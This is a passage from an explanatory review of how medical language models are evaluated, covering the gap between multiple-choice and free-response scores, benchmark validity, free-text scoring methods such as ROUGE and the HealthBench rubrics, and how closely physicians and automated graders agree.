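Singh and colleagues found the largest fall in scores when they compared multiple-choice questions with free-response versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B dropped by an average of 39.43 percentage points, a figure cited in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Unlike most of these studies, Singh and colleagues also gave both versions to people, and the human score fell by 22.29 points. Philipp and colleagues note that people generally find it harder to recall an answer than to recognize one. If the human fall is a fair guide, any test-taker would experience more than half of the models' fall, and the remaining 17 points or so might be peculiar to language models.

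### An organ that does not exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested language models on a fictional organ, the Glianorex, so no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They had language models write textbooks about the organ and produced multiple-choice questions from these in English and French. Physicians scored 27%, about the same as guessing, while the models averaged 64%.

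This is strong evidence that models can find the expected answer without knowing the subject. But language models also wrote the questions, and the right answers may have had a style or level of detail that other models could detect. Exam boards review their questions to remove such hints, so the result does not show that 64 points of a MedQA score come from test-taking skill. This concern applies more directly to benchmarks such as RxQA and TreatmentPC, whose questions a language model wrote.

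### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

Exam scores rank people sensibly partly because the same questions tend to be hard for most candidates. García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave unaltered questions to 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 to check whether the same ones are hard for models.

The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, while the average candidate scored 65.3% in medicine and less in nursing and pharmacy. For 828 questions, the team could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

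Some of the disagreement was inevitable, because all 12 configurations answered the same 80.7% of the questions correctly, and those questions cannot be ranked by difficulty. The team therefore simulated models that share the human order of difficulty but are better overall. Even with most scores at the maximum, the simulation gave a correlation of 0.63. It also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but there were actually 147. There was no question that most configurations missed and at least 80% of candidates answered correctly.

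In another set of 147 questions, which partly overlaps with the first, the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. On average, 24.4% of candidates answered these questions correctly, while 79.5% of the models' answers were correct. When the models were wrong, they chose the candidates' most popular answer about as often as expected from its plausibility.

These results show that the models differ from the candidates in more than ability, so we can't simply apply evidence about what a 90% score indicates in a Spanish doctor to a model with the same score. They don't show that the models lack understanding, since a system that has read far more than any student should find obscure facts easier.

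### The construct-validity argument

Alaa and colleagues turn that point into a general rule in a 2025 position paper. They argue that licensing exams work for people because decades of research have connected the scores with what doctors later do, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the connection holds for language models. They conclude that anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of medical ability should provide evidence for that interpretation before ranking models by it.

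They borrow three kinds of evidence from psychology and illustrate them with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. A test has *criterion validity* if its scores predict something that matters, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. It has *content validity* if its questions cover the whole subject. One review found that the inventory fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression and left out agitation. A test has *construct validity* in the narrow sense if its scores agree with other measures of the same trait and not with measures of different traits. Psychologists now mostly treat all three as evidence for construct validity in the broad sense.

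MedQA does poorly on criterion validity, content validity and agreement with other measures. In the experiment with matched hospital notes, GPT-4's success on an exam question hardly predicted its success on similar real cases, which indicates weak criterion validity. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA's content has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and that real notes mention far more medical concepts than MedQA questions do, many of them irrelevant to the decision. To test agreement between measures, they compared how seven models ranked on MedQA and on the hospital notes. The rank correlation is about zero, based on the figures in their table.

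The comparison of rankings is the weakest part because it covers only seven models and shares the limitations of the experiment with matched notes. Alaa and colleagues suggest that researchers and clinicians work out a better way to match exam questions with similar patients. The argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because even if MedQA predicted real performance well, somebody would have had to check that it did.

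Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation scores, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Leaderboards could then rank benchmarks as well as models. They also answer three objections to benchmarks. Some critics say that medicine changes too fast for a fixed test, some want to measure the effect on clinical decisions instead, and others prefer simulated conversations. They reply that most researchers can't install a model in a hospital, and that a simulated conversation is also a constructed test that needs validating.

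### In defence of multiple choice

Good multiple-choice questions test more than recall. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* describes carefully designed ones as reliable measures of comprehension and application as well. *Prompting the Question* summarizes the NBME guide as emphasizing clinical reasoning, well-structured cases and avoiding hints. In the MedQA question about the man back from Cancun, for example, a student has to connect the unprotected sex, the white cells and the negative culture, and set aside the diabetes, before seeing "chlamydia" in the list helps.

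Many questions are easier than that. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that most of the easiest fifth of questions from PANCE, the US exam for physician assistants, need only one memorized pair, such as a condition and its classic drug, and no weighing of two plausible answers. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite research in which only about a third of medical benchmark questions required several steps of reasoning. A high score on a mixed set can therefore reflect a lot of simple recall, for people as well as models.

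The more important defence is that a fall in score without the options doesn't prove the models were guessing blindly when they had them. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the models produced 51% of the answers unaided, which they couldn't have done by luck. If they had known only those answers and guessed blindly at the rest, they would have scored about 63% with the options, but they scored 82%. Faulty open questions and verbal hints may explain some of the 19-point difference, but much of it probably comes from partial knowledge that doctors use too, such as knowing enough to rule out two of the four drugs.

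Wen and colleagues are among the sharper critics of the multiple-choice format, but they want to keep it because it is cheap and its scoring is unambiguous. They suggest adding near-miss options, swapping in synonyms, and including some questions with no correct option. They admit they did not test people on their altered questions. They expect people would mostly do well, but would often go wrong if "none of the above" appeared beside a correct answer, because of the exam strategies students learn.

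### What the experiments refute and what they leave standing

The experiments show that a multiple-choice score overstates how many similar problems a model could solve without the options. When the options are removed, the scores of models from 2026 fall much further than they would if the list were only a convenient way of recording answers. A model that reliably picks the right answer can still fail to notice when none of the options is correct. An exam result also does not automatically mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

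These results don't show that the models have merely memorized the exams, since large models mostly keep their answers when the options change position and answer about half of the questions without options. Multiple choice can still be used to find out whether a model lacks basic knowledge, because a model that can't recognize the right drug among four is unlikely to name it unprompted.

How much these failures persist depends on the test. By 2025, shuffling the options caused little trouble for most large models, but removing the options still lowered scores in September 2026. The evidence from questions with the right answer missing is older or narrower. The newest models Bedi and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and Lasik and colleagues could not afford to test the flagship commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1's small loss suggests that this weakness may be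 fading in reasoning models, but Qwen3.5-122B, a year newer, still lost 35 points on the Polish graduates' exam.

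## How free-text answers are scored

A model can word a good free-text answer in many ways, so a program can't score it just by checking for the right letter, as it can with multiple-choice questions. Researchers score free-text answers in four main ways.

| Method | What the grader receives | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The answer and a reference answer | Share of matching words | A dangerous answer in familiar words scores well |
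| Rating scale | The question and the answer | A grade, such as 1 to 5 | Graders understand the grades differently |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers | A winner | The better of two bad answers wins |
| Rubric | The conversation, the answer and a list of criteria | Points | Faults and merits outside the list don't count |

### Word overlap with a reference answer

The method that requires the fewest resources compares the model's answer with one written in advance. ROUGE is a family of overlap measures first used to check summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. The usual score combines precision and recall, as token F1 does in cloze tests.

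Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, so the reference answer is "It is not safe to take ibuprofen for a headache while you are on warfarin."

| Model's answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| It is not safe to take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin. | 0.89 |
| It is safe to take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin. | 0.85 |
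| Please avoid ibuprofen, because warfarin makes bleeding more likely. | 0.17 |

All 11 words of the second answer appear in the 15-word reference in the same order, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 73%, which gives a score of 0.85. The missing "not" lowers its score by 0.04. The third answer gives good advice and a reason for it, but the only words it shares with the reference are the two drug names.

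BERTScore is one of the measures that represent meanings as lists of numbers and compare them, so it can match "blood thinner" with "anticoagulant". A language model produces a list for each word in both texts, based partly on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. The dangerous answer can still score high, because each of its words has a close match in the reference and the missing "not" is only one of the reference's 15 words.

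Both measures also depend on the quality of the reference answers, which varies considerably in LiveQA and MedicationQA. An overlap score is easy to compute and reproducible, which is useful for tasks with one expected wording, but advice to patients rarely has one.

### Ratings on a scale

A grader can instead read the answer and grade it. Physicians did this for Med-PaLM, and LLM judges now often do it in their place. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge rates answers to PatientSafetyBench, a set of risky patient questions, from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The risks include bad medical advice, overconfident diagnosis and stigmatizing language. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 88.8% of the judge's safe-or-unsafe labels.

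The benchmark's original score is the average grade, but Shi and colleagues report the share of answers graded 1 or 2. If one model gets a 2 for every answer, and another gets a 1 for half of them and a 3 for the rest, both average 2, but by the second measure the first model is safe 100% of the time and the other 50%. The second measure depends on how graders separate a 2 from a 3, which is where they are most likely to differ.

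Scoring scales also depend on assumptions about who is answering. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol apply a similar scale to 100,000 answers from HealthCareMagic, an online service where patients consult doctors. Only 27.7% got a 1 or a 2. Some of the answers were no doubt careless, but the criteria include "unlicensed medical practice", and a firm diagnosis may be ordinary from a doctor even if it would be alarming from a chatbot.

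In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports using expert ratings to audit its own consumer chatbot. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses for accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction following and help with health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free ChatGPT users receive, above both the physicians and the older models. It also found fewer specific failures in that model's answers, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for information that the reply depended on.

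This test is better evidence about consumer advice than an exam score, because experts read whole answers to realistic questions. However, the company tested its own product on conversations it chose. Reviewers may also recognize a chatbot's style, even without labels. The physicians had to write a single reply, which is a small and slightly unusual part of a doctor's work.

### Choosing the better of two answers

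People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade either one. The doctors who worked on the Lavita benchmark compared answers this way. The simplest result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins.

To rank many models, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength s. The probability that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

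If graders prefer A to B 70% of the time, A's strength is 0.85 higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C 70% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. Graders therefore don't have to compare every pair, which would take 66 comparisons per question for 12 models. The formula assumes that a single scale can describe the graders' preferences, which fails if they like A for its accuracy, B for its brevity and C for its kindness.

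The larger problem is that preferences don't measure answers against a fixed standard. If two replies to the message about Dad's chest pain both recommend an antacid and neither mentions an ambulance, the kinder one wins. A model could win every comparison like this and still be dangerous. Graders may also favour the longer answer, and LLM judges sometimes favour whichever answer they read first, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

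### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric replaces one overall verdict on an answer with separate judgements on several criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example in medicine. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

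Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. The LLM judge, which is GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It repeats this for every criterion. The score for the conversation is

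score = points earned / sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5, 3 and −8 points, and an answer meets the first two and the last. It earns 7 + 5 − 8 = 4 points, which is divided by the 15 points available from the positive criteria to give a score of 0.27. Without the penalty, the score would have been 12/15, or 0.80. Meeting a negative criterion always lowers the points earned, which can confuse first-time readers of a rubric.

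The overall score is the average over conversations, so each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of test software, gives the breakdown of the criteria:

| What the criterion assesses | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Context awareness, such as asking for missing facts | 16% |
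| Communication quality | 8% |
| Following instructions | 4% |

Because completeness carries so much weight, an answer that includes more points has more chances to score. This probably helps explain the physicians' results on HealthBench. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. Those who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). The physicians without AI probably gave better advice than a score of 0.13 implies, but wrote what they thought the person needed and left out much of what the criteria list.

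HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, so its average score is quite precise. In Inspect Evals' runs on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If scores vary as much across the full set, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points either way. This margin accounts only for the choice of conversations, and using a different judge or rewording the criteria could change the score much more.

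### Negative scores

An answer with serious faults can score below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how with a message from a clinician whose haemophilia patient has a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. These are the criteria they list:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
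| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The answer came from DR. INFO, a medical assistant made by the authors' company, Synduct. It earned −3 of 25 points, a score of −0.12. The rubric counts the missing call for help twice, deducting ten points and withholding another ten. With a call in its first sentence, the same answer would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. With the call further down, it would have avoided the deduction but still missed the other ten points, scoring 7/25, or 0.28. The physicians evidently cared where in the reply the call for help appears.

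Published accounts differ on what happens to the −0.12. The pseudocode from Ravichandran and colleagues sets every negative score to zero before averaging. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. For three conversations with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, the first method gives 0.27 and the second gives 0.10.

The second method is the right one. Inspect Evals describes it explicitly, and the results OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models are good indirect evidence for it. GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench but 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. If every negative score had counted as zero, a single answer with a score of 0.6 would have raised the reported average to 0.1%, and GPT-4o surely gave at least one such answer in a thousand. Its average was probably below zero, and OpenAI reported it as zero.

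This affects comparisons between companies' products. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for DR. INFO on HealthBench Hard, against OpenAI's published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they scored their own system as the pseudocode describes, some of that lead comes from the way the scores were calculated, and how much depends on how many of DR. INFO's answers scored below zero.

The choice of judge and software can have a larger effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 on 250 of the Hard conversations in Inspect Evals, which uses the small model GPT-4o mini as its judge, whereas OpenAI had reported 0.02. Claude also scored higher than o1 in Inspect Evals but lower in OpenAI's results. The smaller sample may explain part of the gap, but chance alone could not plausibly produce 18 points. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model judged the answers.

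### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the original HealthBench as approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning roughly that the remaining differences in their scores have more to do with inconsistent grading than with better answers. HealthBench Consensus, a subset scored only on criteria that several physicians had validated, leaves little room for improvement because all five models in the card already score between 95.1 and 95.6.

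OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026, instead of HealthBench. The 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI reports that gains on this benchmark have predicted gains on the company's private tests much better than gains on HealthBench have.

OpenAI deliberately made the test hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the conversations come from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and that the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI's announcement, as reposted by traeai, specifies that the overrepresented conversations were the most difficult "for our models".

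These were the scores at the release:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians answered questions in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. This is a stronger comparison than asking them about other specialties. But 43.7 is a low score for specialists under these conditions, and the rubric may again be part of the reason. A cardiologist answering a colleague will leave out what the colleague already knows, and may lose points for it.

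Selecting conversations that models fail can make equally good systems score differently. Suppose systems A and B each handle 80% of ordinary conversations well, and their failures are unrelated. A test designer takes 100 conversations, 20 of which A failed, and makes those failures 3.5 times as common. The test now has the equivalent of 70 failures and 80 successes for A, so A scores 53%. B still scores about 80% because the designer selected for A's failures, which are unrelated to B's.

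OpenAI selected conversations on which its own models had failed, which should have put those models at a disadvantage to everyone else, including the physicians. This selection therefore doesn't explain GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians, though the criteria may still have favoured its style. Comparisons over time are more doubtful, because a later model can beat the ones used for selection partly by failing on different conversations, which the test doesn't contain.

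The score also doesn't estimate how often a system will help or be wrong in ordinary practice. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. The same product scored 59.0 on the benchmark. These numbers can both be right because the doctors gave a yes-or-no verdict on everyday questions, while the benchmark awards points for thoroughness on questions chosen to be difficult. The doctors' ratings, however, would be of little use for comparing good models.

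### Adjusting for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a company could raise its score by making its model write more. OpenAI began reporting length-adjusted scores in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). It estimated the effect of length by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed.

An answer of 2,000 characters, a little over 300 words, gets no adjustment. For each additional 500 characters, the score falls by 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, or 1,185 over the neutral length, so its score falls by 1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47 = 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

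The table gives the results for five models from OpenAI's September 2026 card, before and after adjustment.

| Model | Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 → 64.7 | 56.9 → 58.3 | 34.2 → 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 → 60.5 | 55.6 → 57.0 | 31.1 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 → 57.7 | 58.7 → 57.0 | 34.3 → 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 → 55.7 | 55.4 → 55.8 | 31.4 → 32.0 |
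| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 → 51.8 | 58.4 → 56.5 | 33.8 → 31.5 |

Adjustment doesn't change the order of the models on HealthBench Professional, but it widens the gap between first and last from 11.0 to 12.9 points. The order changes considerably on the other two tests. On HealthBench, Astra moves from third to first, overtaking GPT-5.6 Terra, which has the highest unadjusted score. On HealthBench Hard, Sol moves from last place to second, while GPT-5.5 drops from third place to last place. Several of the gaps on HealthBench are small enough that they could be due to chance.

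The adjustment is convenient for OpenAI because its newest model, Astra, writes shorter answers to HealthBench than GPT-5.5 did. Without the adjustment, Astra scores 1.5 points lower than an older model. But the September card uses the same penalties as the May card, so OpenAI did not tune them to Astra's results, and it publishes both the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

A better objection is that one rate can't suit every answer. A discharge letter may need 4,000 characters, while a relative facing an emergency needs two sentences. The formula also has no floor for short answers, so taken literally it would give an empty reply a 12-point bonus on HealthBench. And the rate comes from OpenAI's models, so it may be too harsh or too lenient for another company's model if it uses extra words differently.

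Scores from different documents are also hard to compare. The gpt-oss results give o3, a model from 2025, a HealthBench score of 59.8, which is higher than any in the table above. OpenAI has since changed its implementation of the benchmark and recalculated scores for earlier models, so the lower scores don't mean that its models have got worse. Scores within one document can change too, as when OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

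### Checklists in LLMEval-Med

LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark from 2025, differs from HealthBench in that its team revises the scoring guide in response to what graders find. Its 2,996 questions come from electronic health records and expert-designed clinical scenarios, and they cover medical knowledge, language understanding, reasoning, text generation, and safety and ethics. Medical experts write checklists of what an answer should contain, and an LLM judge uses them to score the answers.

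The team then compares the judge's scores with those of human experts. Where the two differ, it uses the experts' feedback to improve the checklists and the judge's instructions. For example, if an expert notices that the judge has marked down a good answer because the checklist omits a legitimate treatment, the team can add that treatment. However, scores from before and after a revision are no longer comparable, and the checklists may become fitted too closely to the models whose answers the experts happened to read.

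### What a rubric can miss

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she fears needles and low blood sugar. The sample rubric gives points for explaining why people need insulin, covering safety monitoring, addressing her fear of needles and referring her to her doctor about doses. It deducts points for invented clinical information and overly technical explanations. The sample reply earns 22 out of 22 points.

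Suppose the reply also told her that she could skip the injection on days when the fear was too strong. This could harm her, but no criterion mentions skipped doses. A strict judge might count the sentence as invented clinical information and deduct eight points. Another judge, asked only whether the reply fabricates facts, could reasonably answer no, and the reply would keep its perfect score. Broad criteria such as "contains unsafe advice" would catch more of these cases, but they require the open-ended judgement that a rubric is supposed to reduce.

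Separate safety tests are another way to look for such harms, so Shi and colleagues tested their models on PatientSafetyBench as well as HealthBench. When they changed the weight given to safe examples in training, they found a trade-off between the two scores. A developer who looked only at HealthBench scores could therefore have chosen a less safe model.

The opposite error is to give no credit for a good idea. A thoughtful reply might suggest that the woman ask a nurse to supervise her first injection, or ask her doctor whether another drug could postpone insulin. Neither suggestion earns points under the sample rubric, and the reply could lose points if it shortened its list of monitoring instructions to make room for them. Whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate good answers, which is harder the more unusual the patient is.

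Because the judge considers each criterion separately, it may also overlook how the parts of a reply fit together. For example, a reply about a father's chest pain could open with "call an ambulance" and close by saying that an antacid and a good night's sleep would probably be fine. The opening would meet a criterion for recommending an ambulance, and the contradiction would not lower the score unless another criterion penalized false reassurance.

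Tone and readability get little weight in HealthBench, where only 8% of criteria concern communication quality. The sample reply addresses the woman's fear with three bullets about fine needles, injection technique and pumps, and earns all six points for it. A nurse might have started by asking what frightened her. Readability formulas don't solve this problem, since most are based on word and sentence length. "Stop your insulin if you feel sick" would score as very readable, even though it is dangerous advice for many people with diabetes.

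## How far physicians and automated graders agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a rubric criterion, which limits how closely any automated grader can match them. How much physicians appear to disagree depends partly on how researchers measure agreement.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose physicians A and B each judge whether 100 answers meet a criterion.

| | B: met | B: not met |
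|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 70 | 10 |
| **A: not met** | 10 | 10 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which the two physicians give the same verdict, here 80%. But because each says "met" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of the answers by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. For *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians checked each of 1,020 criteria for faults. They agreed 93.7% of the time, but their kappa was close to zero because they approved almost every criterion and rarely found fault with the same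 one.

The F1 score is 2 × 70/(80 + 80) = 0.875 for "met" and 2 × 10/(20 + 20) = 0.50 for "not met". *Macro-F1* is the average of the two, 0.69, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with physician A on 80% of the answers, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), used mostly for ratings on a scale, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the ICC for the table is 0.38 for one physician's verdict and 0.55 for the average of both physicians' verdicts. Researchers publish both kinds, and readers can easily confuse them.

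### Where HealthBench's physicians disagreed

OpenAI had physicians grade many model answers to check HealthBench's automated grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each being one criterion applied to one answer. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a judgement. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

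Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the verdicts by source. Which physician graded the response accounted for 2.4%, which means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

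The statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so the remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers that physicians agree on, such as whether an answer mentions an ambulance. Physicians' verdicts differ in 22.5% of pairs, which implies a disagreement variance of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement about particular cases makes up about 60% of the total variance, which is still the largest part.

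Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. Disagreement rates did not differ clearly between medical specialties. A program given the full text of the conversation, the answer and the criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians disagreed somewhat more often on criteria about asking for missing information (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%) than on those about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). They also agreed more on clearly good or bad answers than on middling ones, partly because the analysis measured quality by the same votes.

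No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreements may be lapses that the same person would later reverse. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

One feature did make a difference. For some conversations, HealthBench records whether physicians saw any uncertainty and where it came from. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders split in each group:

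| Type of conversation | Cases | Split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | Comparison group |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are 28 to 72 in the last group and about 13 to 87 in the first, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. Questions that medicine hasn't settled caused no extra disagreement.

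Physicians can agree that the evidence is inconclusive and that a good reply should admit it. But when facts about the patient are missing, each physician has to imagine them. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain. A physician who pictures a healthy 30-year-old will accept a simple yes, while one who pictures a 75-year-old man on warfarin will want the reply to ask about other medicines first.

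The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison does not appear to adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying in each group. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmark designers add the missing details to their scenarios. That would probably make graders agree more, but it would also make the scenarios less like the messages that chatbots receive, because lay people do leave out details such as their age, medicines and travel.

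### Automated graders beside physicians

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts, while physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas think the grader's score mostly reflects the physicians' own disagreement. Results are broadly similar in three other comparisons, from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 medical benchmarks; JHealthBench-L; and the German study by Philipp and colleagues.

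| Test | Measure | Automated grader | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | 0.57–0.73 |
| MedHELM | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Japanese HealthBench | Balanced F1 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| German clinical questions | Kappa | 0.694 | 0.709 |

The measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable, and in two of the rows even that comparison is unfair.

MedHELM's grader is a "jury" of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model rates an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of all nine ratings. Twenty clinicians rated some of the same answers. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree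 with each other.

The evidence that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other is thin. It comes from only 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the jury's score runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury scored lower than the clinicians on the 31 clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46) and higher on the 25 answers to patients (0.63 against 0.52). The same comparison would also put BERTScore, at 0.44 overall, ahead of the clinicians, which is not credible because BERTScore measures word similarity and can overlook a missing "not".

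In the Japanese study, all nine grader configurations agreed with the physicians' final labels more closely than the physicians had agreed with each other (0.756). The closest match came from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with reasoning switched off. But the physicians' score compares two unreviewed opinions, while the final labels came after a further review had settled disagreements and removed many individual mistakes.

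If two physicians each give the right verdict 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on only about 76% of verdicts (0.86² + 0.14²). The Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6%, so each of them may have matched the final labels about as well as the best grader did.

In a fairer comparison by Philipp and colleagues, ten physicians used reference answers to judge five models' short answers to 200 German flashcard questions. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. Comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine raised the average to 0.709, using the same verdicts. The best of nine automated graders, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten physicians, while the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327. A strong model can therefore come close to a typical physician on this task, but automated graders vary widely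 in quality.

Agreement also depends on the task. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports 89% agreement between graders and experts on structured fact checks of hospital summaries, and 73% on mental-health counselling. Narrower questions seem to raise agreement. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates personal health assistants, replacing general principles with yes-or-no criteria raised agreement between the grader and experts from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787.

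### How a grader can agree and still be wrong

An automated grader may agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other, but that rate doesn't show whether its errors are too generous or too harsh. Suppose two graders each get 15 verdicts in 100 wrong. The first is too generous about as often as it is too harsh, so its errors mostly cancel out in a model's average score. The second grader's errors are all too generous, which adds 15 points to the average. If it makes those errors only on fluent, confident answers, models that write that way will rise in the ranking.

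Some measures of agreement cannot detect whether a grader scores consistently higher or lower than clinicians. Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to have the same average and spread before calculating the ICC. If their jury had given every answer one point more than the clinicians did, the ICC would have been the same.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested directly for such a leaning. Afrasyab cut the second half of the user's last message from each of 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models. A good reply would point out that something was missing. Four LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, agreed fairly well with each other in assessing the replies (kappa 0.65). Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, then judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model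 had written them.

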